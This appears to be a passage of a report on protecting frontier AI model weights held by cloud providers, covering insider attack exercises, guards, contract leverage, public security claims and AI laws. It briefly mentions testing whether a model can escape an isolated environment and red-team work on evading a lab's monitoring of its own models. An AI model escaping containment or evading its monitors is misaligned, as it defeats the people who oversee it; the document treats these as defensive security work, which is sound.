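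Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, and to monitor each run live. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defense, the environment's configuration.

Before the weights arrive on rented machines, a lab's engineers can try every known route from those machines to the outside world, and they can try again after each change to the network. This would catch an honest mistake like Irregular's. The lab also needs unannounced tests and continuous monitoring to catch a dishonest administrator who reopens a connection after the test.

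### Agreed attack exercises

A simulated attack tests several controls together. Under DORA, a provider that supports a critical function must cooperate fully in its customer's "threat-led" penetration tests, in which testers imitate the methods of attackers who might target that customer. The Commission's rules also allow several customers to run these tests jointly.

A lab and its provider could plan an exercise like this:

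1. Put a file of random data on the rented machines, as large as the weights and behind the same protections. The testers' goal is to get it out.
2. Give the testers an insider's starting point, such as a technician's badge with no login, or an administrator's login with no access to the building.
3. Tell only a few people on each side. The guards and the staff who watch for intrusions should not know.
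4. Mark other customers' systems as off limits, and let either side stop the exercise at once.
5. Record how far the testers got, who noticed and how long it took.
6. Fix the weaknesses and run the same attack again.

The second step makes the exercise much more useful. RAND's ten SL3 attackers would have around 170 person-weeks over four months, while four testers working for two weeks have eight. The testers would waste most of that time if they first had to trick their way into the building. Starting with a badge lets them find out what a dishonest technician could do, which is the lab's real question.

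A test can show the lab that a route exists but can't rule one out, because the testers may miss it in the time they have. A provider may also assign its best people to the lab's section that month if it learns of the test.

An exercise can even partly test a provider's protections against its own executives, which the standard reports barely cover. With a senior executive's agreement, the testers could send a technician an order in that executive's name to pull a drive and hand it to a courier. A technician who refuses or calls the lab provides better evidence than any policy document. But a real executive could threaten to fire the technician, and testers cannot ethically simulate that threat.

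### Guards, cages and leaving

If a lab still doesn't trust the provider's staff near its machines, it can station its own people there. A guard at the door of a locked cage can check every visitor, count the drives and watch repairs. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time employees once holidays and illness are included. Keeping two guards on duty at each of five sites would take about fifty people. The guards would also be insiders whom the lab has to vet, and they could do nothing about an administrator who logs in from elsewhere.

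A provider's objections to a cage are strongest in a general cloud, where it may move work between machines and replace broken parts at any hour. A cage is easier to arrange in a building where the lab already rents a fixed space. As an intermediate option, the provider can set aside a hall for the lab and admit only a short list of technicians, with one of the lab's employees present.

Switching providers is the most expensive response to a bad audit. DORA requires banks to plan for a switch when a provider supports a critical function. They must identify alternatives, test their exit plans, and secure a transition period during which the old provider keeps the service running. A lab needs such a plan even if it never switches, because without one it can do little when an audit goes badly. The lab should work out how long it would take to adapt its software to another company's chips, and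 how it would confirm that the old provider had destroyed every copy of the weights.

A lab that moves into its own building chooses the guards, cameras and network equipment. The people working there who could steal the weights are then the lab's own staff, and its customers will want outside evidence about those staff.

### Who needs the deal more

Even large banks with legal backing have found it hard to negotiate with cloud companies. ING, UniCredit and others formed the European Cloud User Coalition in 2021 to agree on common security standards. In *The European Cloud User Coalition and the pursuit of cloud consistency*, five members told Finextra that reaching agreement with providers one at a time took a lot of work.

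A frontier lab may spend far more with one provider than any bank does, and a newer AI cloud may depend on a single lab for much of its income. Such a lab can reasonably ask for an inspector or a separate hall. But a lab may also need chips urgently. If one provider offers 50,000 chips in January but refuses any audit, and another accepts audits but can't deliver until June, a lab in a close race will be tempted to sign with the first.

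The lab doesn't have to accept all of the first provider's terms. It could use that provider's machines only for work that doesn't need its most valuable weights. It could also agree on an inspection within 90 days and hold back part of the payment until the inspection takes place. Holding back money is a more believable threat than leaving, since both companies know the lab needs the chips.

It helps to know what terms other customers have obtained. Contracts that publicly traded cloud companies file with the SEC may show some of them, although the companies may redact terms that are both immaterial to investors and treated as private.

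Before commercial negotiations begin, the lab's security staff should decide which requests the provider must meet before the lab moves its weights, and get an executive to agree in writing. If they can get only two requests accepted, the best choices are probably to have an inspector compare the list of people who can enter the halls with the list of people who hold administrator accounts, and to run an attack exercise that starts from a technician's badge. Neither requires the provider to open its halls to a competitor, and both address the insiders whom audit reports cover least well.

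## Writing and checking a public claim about weight security

A lab that has read its provider's reports, tested a data hall and negotiated an inspection still has to decide what to tell the public. Readers can't see the evidence, so to judge a claim they need to know which weights and attackers it covers, what the evidence is and how old it is. Labs have mostly published lists of security measures instead.

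### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable controls is a good place to start. Anthropic does not say who operates each one, so the last column is a judgment based on how rented data centers usually work.

| Control | Does it depend on the provider in a rented data center? |
|---|---|
| Limit on how fast data can leave | Yes, if the provider runs the switches |
| Second employee approves access to weights | Partly; the provider's administrators may have another way in |
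| Only approved software runs on employees' devices | No |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Slightly; the cloud's login system has to require them |
| Only approved devices can reach systems with weights | Partly; the cloud may enforce the rule |
| Weights can't go to storage outside the perimeter | Yes; the cloud's software enforces the rule |
| Privileged cloud logins expire every hour | Yes, for the same reason |
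| Separation between networks | Yes, below the lab's operating system |
| Central security monitoring | Partly; the lab sees only the logs it receives |
| Sensitive operations refused from unapproved networks | Yes; the cloud's software refuses them |

Only the rule about software on employees' devices works entirely on Anthropic's own equipment. The other nine may work very well, but a reader who relies on them must also rely on Amazon, Google, Microsoft or a smaller company.

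Anthropic also wrote that it had "attempted to broadly align" its security program with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) made a stronger claim, listing all three among the audit reports and certificates the company had obtained. These examinations were of Anthropic. The big cloud companies don't take part in their customers' SOC 2 examinations, so Anthropic's auditor probably didn't examine the data centers, which the cloud companies' own reports cover.

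The most direct public statement about providers is in a table near the end of the same 2025 document, where Anthropic wrote that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls." It named nine kinds, including multi-factor authentication, audit logging, penetration testing and protection against insider threats, but the list doesn't mention doors, guards or drives. Anthropic also did not say how it checks that partners meet the requirement, or what happens if one doesn't.

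The document's discussion of physical security mostly leaves out data centers. Anthropic described physical attacks as people breaking into its offices to steal devices or plant surveillance equipment, or coercing its employees. The physical measures it listed included office security, guest management and the destruction of storage media. It listed attacks on cloud providers as a supply-chain threat, but the supply-chain measures it described were about checking software packages.

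The data center goals in the October 2026 roadmap begin to fill this gap, but the public version doesn't say which improvements they include. Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027, so it could meet that target without finishing the data center items, and readers couldn't tell. There is some reason to watch for this, because Anthropic reported in the same update that it had built prototype environments to see how its work would run under extreme security but had not focused on matching physical controls "in favor of other work."

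rud.is summarizes an unusually frank remark in the August 2026 Risk Report that providers' security maturity is uneven. The remark is useful because providers' certificates all look much the same. However, the summary names no providers, so a reader can't tell whether the weakest one holds an old model or the best one. This could matter a lot, because Anthropic now has an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than anything it has released. The blogger thezvi (2026) argued in *Anthropic Risk Report* that theft of this model would be extremely bad, and objected that its weights have only ASL-3 protection, which doesn't cover state attackers.

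### Controls, levels and outside estimates

Other labs have described their security differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with a particular RAND level for most of the dangerous capabilities it tracked. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework was closer to Anthropic's approach. It listed kinds of security controls for highly capable models and called for outside auditors to validate those controls regularly. Both companies may have changed their rules since.

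Unlike a list of controls, a RAND security level specifies the kind of attacker a lab claims it can stop. A level is also easier to overstate. To show that it has reached SL3, a lab needs evidence that a criminal syndicate would probably fail to steal the weights, whereas to support a claim about hardware security keys, it only has to show that it has them. Neither a level nor a list makes clear whether a provider's technicians count as insiders. This is less of a problem for Google than for most labs because it runs its own data centers.

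Outsiders sometimes assign a lab a security level when the lab hasn't stated one. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3, a level that covers insiders. That seems too high for Anthropic, which excludes sophisticated insiders from its promise. Both statements could be true if SL3 covers only weaker insiders, but then a reader who takes "SL3" to include protection against a dishonest administrator would be misled.

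### What redaction hides

According to rud.is, Anthropic attached caveats to six of its ten controls in the August report, then redacted them without saying which six controls had them. A caveat could be serious, such as the speed limit not yet applying at one provider, or minor, such as a few old laptops still being able to run unapproved software. Nine of the ten controls depend at least slightly on the provider, so at least five of the six with caveats do too, though the caveats themselves may have nothing to do with providers.

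Anthropic has good reason to hide some of this, because a thief who knew which control had an exception would know where to start. In the August report, the company also gives a newer reason for withholding a different set of weaknesses, the ways to get around its monitoring of its own AI models. It withheld these partly to keep them out of future training data, where the models could learn them.

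But a reader who can't see the caveats has to guess how bad they are, and that guess can determine the reader's conclusion. The August report modestly reassured thezvi, on the condition that the redacted failures "don't change things much." That is a sensible way to read a redacted document, but it makes the conclusion depend on text that no outsider can read.

Labs could redact less, because much of what readers need would be of little use to a thief. The date of the last test, the kind of organization that ran it and the kind of attacker the test imitated help readers judge the claim. The alarm's exact threshold, the names of the people who can approve access, and any flaw the lab hasn't fixed mainly help a thief. For each of the six caveats, Anthropic could have written beside the control whether the exception concerned its own staff or a provider, and whether it expected to close the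 exception within the year.

A lab can also publish a hash of the full document. The hash reveals nothing about the redacted passages, but it prevents the lab from secretly rewriting one after a theft, because a court or reviewer could later check the full text against the hash.

### Reviewers who see the full text

Anthropic shares the full, unredacted roadmap with all its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees that helps choose the board. This makes an outright lie risky, since any employee could notice it. Employees are less likely to catch wishful thinking, which they may share, and most have no way of knowing what happens in a rented data hall.

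An outside reviewer can confirm that the redacted parts of a report don't contradict the text around them. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report, it gave all the redacted text to the nonprofit METR and to an internal stress-testing team, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Because reviewers can check for contradictions, every such review should include a public answer to that question.

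METR's review of the February 2026 report shows that a reviewer with privileged access can still reach an unfavorable verdict. The section METR reviewed argued that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models automating research and development with catastrophic results. The reviewers, who had seen non-public material, wrote in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," citing significant problems with the rigor of the argument.

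Anthropic planned to revise the section, so METR (2026) published two reviews, one of the report as first received and one anticipating the changes. It recommended the original review to readers and explained how the two differed. Publishing both is good practice because otherwise a lab could fix its text in response to a draft review, and the public would see only the milder review of the improved text.

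METR did not review weight security, and a review of it would be harder to arrange. The reviewer would need the cloud's SOC 2 report and perhaps the building operator's, and the lab usually can't share the cloud's report without the cloud's permission. The lab should ask for the right to show these documents to a reviewer when it negotiates the contract. The reviewer would also need to do some testing. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its AI models and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. According to thezvi, Anthropic already knew of weaknesses more severe than any of these.

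Anthropic's rules require an outside review only in rare cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, gives two conditions: the model must be "highly capable," and Anthropic must consider the report "significantly redacted." Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model is highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Weights become worth stealing long before either point. Anthropic also both redacts the report and decides whether the redactions are significant.

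Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested a review for the August report. Requesting one would be a natural way to get an independent opinion on the six caveats.

### A worked claim

The invented chain of lab, cloud provider, building operator and unaudited guard firm shows how a lab could do better. Suppose the lab wants to publish a statement on December 1, 2026, and has read the reports and carried out several of the direct tests.

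| What the lab wants to rely on | Evidence | Evidence ends | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people approve each administrator's access | Cloud's SOC 2 Type 2 report; 60 sampled requests, no exceptions | September 30, 2026 | 2 months |
| Nobody on the cloud's staff can both enter the hall and administer the servers | An inspector's comparison of the two lists | November 10, 2026 | 3 weeks |
| One insider can't get the weights out | A two-week attack exercise, with one team given a technician's badge and another an administrator's login | October 20, 2026 | 6 weeks |
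| The weights decrypt only for approved software | The lab's check of the chips' signed statements | November 30, 2026 | 1 day |
| Data leaves at no more than 10 megabits per second | Timed transfers on every connection | November 17, 2026 | 2 weeks |
| Guards admit only people on the cloud's list | Operator's Type 2 report | December 31, 2025 | 11 months |
| The guards themselves are trustworthy | None | None | None |

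The lab should next decide which attackers this evidence covers. The exercise is the best evidence about a dishonest technician or administrator acting alone. It is also some evidence about outside criminals, because a gang that steals one administrator's login would start with roughly the same access as the second team. But a real gang could keep trying for months, while the testers had only two weeks. None of the evidence covers an executive who can give orders to both groups, or a state that singles out the lab.

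The weakest assumption is that no guard also has administrative access to the servers. Most of the protection against the cloud's insiders depends on nobody having both physical and administrative access. The inspector checked this by comparing two lists of the cloud's employees, but neither list includes the guards. Someone could get a job as a guard without a background check, obtain an administrator's stolen login, and have both kinds of access. The testers never tried this combination because each team had only one kind of access.

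Small doubts about the other six rows add up. Suppose the lab is 95% sure of each of the six and 80% sure of the guards, and its mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all seven are true is then about 59% (0.95^6 × 0.8), so the lab shouldn't write that every protection is in place. The remaining 41% isn't the chance of theft, because when one layer fails, the others still give some protection.

With this evidence, the lab could publish something like:

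> We keep one copy of our best model's weights in a data hall that another company runs. As of December 1, 2026, we think it unlikely that a criminal group, or one employee of that company acting alone, could copy the weights from this hall. Testers who started with either a technician's badge or an administrator's login tried for two weeks and failed. We do not claim to stop several insiders working together, anyone with both physical access and an administrator's login, executives of the companies involved, or governments that target us. This statement does not cover our own employees. Our oldest important evidence, on who entered the building, ends in December 2025, and we have not confirmed the vetting of everyone who can enter. An outside reviewer has seen the details and will publish an opinion. We will update this statement by March 31, 2027, or sooner if we learn that part of it is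 wrong.

The statement deliberately leaves out the word "guards." If the lab announced that nobody checks the guards' backgrounds, thieves would learn that they could try to get in by applying for a job as a guard. The lab should tell the reviewer in full that the guards are unvetted, and have them vetted as soon as it can, preferably before it publishes anything. Readers of the statement still learn that there is a gap in vetting and that the lab doesn't claim to stop the person who might exploit it.

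The March date is there because the operator's next report should arrive in the middle of that month. That report will show whether the guards followed the access list during 2026. If it is late or covers the wrong hall, the lab will have to say so or withdraw part of the claim.

Suppose the cloud also has an ISO 27001 certificate. A marketing department with the same file of evidence might write this instead:

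> Our model weights are protected by industry-leading security. They run in SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certified data centers with guards on duty around the clock, hardware encryption that keeps them private even from the cloud provider, and independently audited controls against insider theft.

Most of this has some basis, so it is a realistic mistake. The cloud does have a SOC 2 report, but that is an auditor's opinion, not a certificate, and it doesn't cover the guards. The guards are on duty, but the sentence lists them as a strength although they are the least examined people in the building. The hardware does keep an ordinary administrator from accessing the weights, but researchers with physical access have defeated such protection using cheap equipment. The auditor tested whether people followed the approval rule, but nobody audited whether the controls would stop a theft.

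Readers also have no way to discover that the second statement is false, because it doesn't specify a date, an attacker or a data hall. If someone stole the weights a month later, the lab could leave the statement on its website unchanged. The first statement is worth reading largely because a theft by one technician would embarrass the lab that published it.

A reader can ask the same questions about a real statement. Does "our systems" include machines the lab rents? Does "insider" include the people who work where those machines are kept? When did someone last test the defenses, and where did the testers start? The lab's press office may not answer a reader, but a large customer or investor has a better chance of getting a reply.

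### What the law requires

AI labs now make legally required statements as well as voluntary ones. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents, so anyone who reads only its Responsible Scaling Policy and Risk Reports will miss part of what it has told regulators and the public.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The text makes no exception for weights on rented machines, so the framework must cover those too. The provision places no duty on the cloud company, and the developer doesn't have to prove that its security practices work.

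The word "unreleased" is also ambiguous. Anthropic has released Claude as a product but has never released its weights. The provision protects much more if "unreleased" describes weights the public can't download than if it describes models nobody outside the company can use yet.

SB 53 lets a developer make redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. The vague marketing version above might comply with that rule, but a lab that claimed to have checked every provider when it hadn't would be taking a legal risk.

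The law is weaker on reporting thefts. It defines unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers its weights were copied, with no resulting death or injury, has no duty under that definition to report it, although the public would probably want to know.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline gives labs another reason to demand faster incident notices from their providers and subcontractors.

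Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest toward checking what labs say. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Those auditors will examine the lab, but they can't enter a cloud company's building unless the lab has negotiated access. Without it, they will probably read the cloud company's SOC 2 report, as the lab did. The audits could still be valuable if the auditors check whether the lab traced its chain of providers and whether its public statements match what it found.

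European law comes closest to covering the data center itself. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its "physical infrastructure." The article does not specify who must own that infrastructure. The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that offers the model, so here too the duty falls on the lab rather than the compute provider.

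Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for these models to help show that they comply. Under the code, signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they mean to stop, including insiders. Specifying the attackers is the first step in writing the kind of claim described above. A signatory that published whether "insiders" includes its cloud provider's technicians would answer a question that Anthropic's policy has left open since May 2025.
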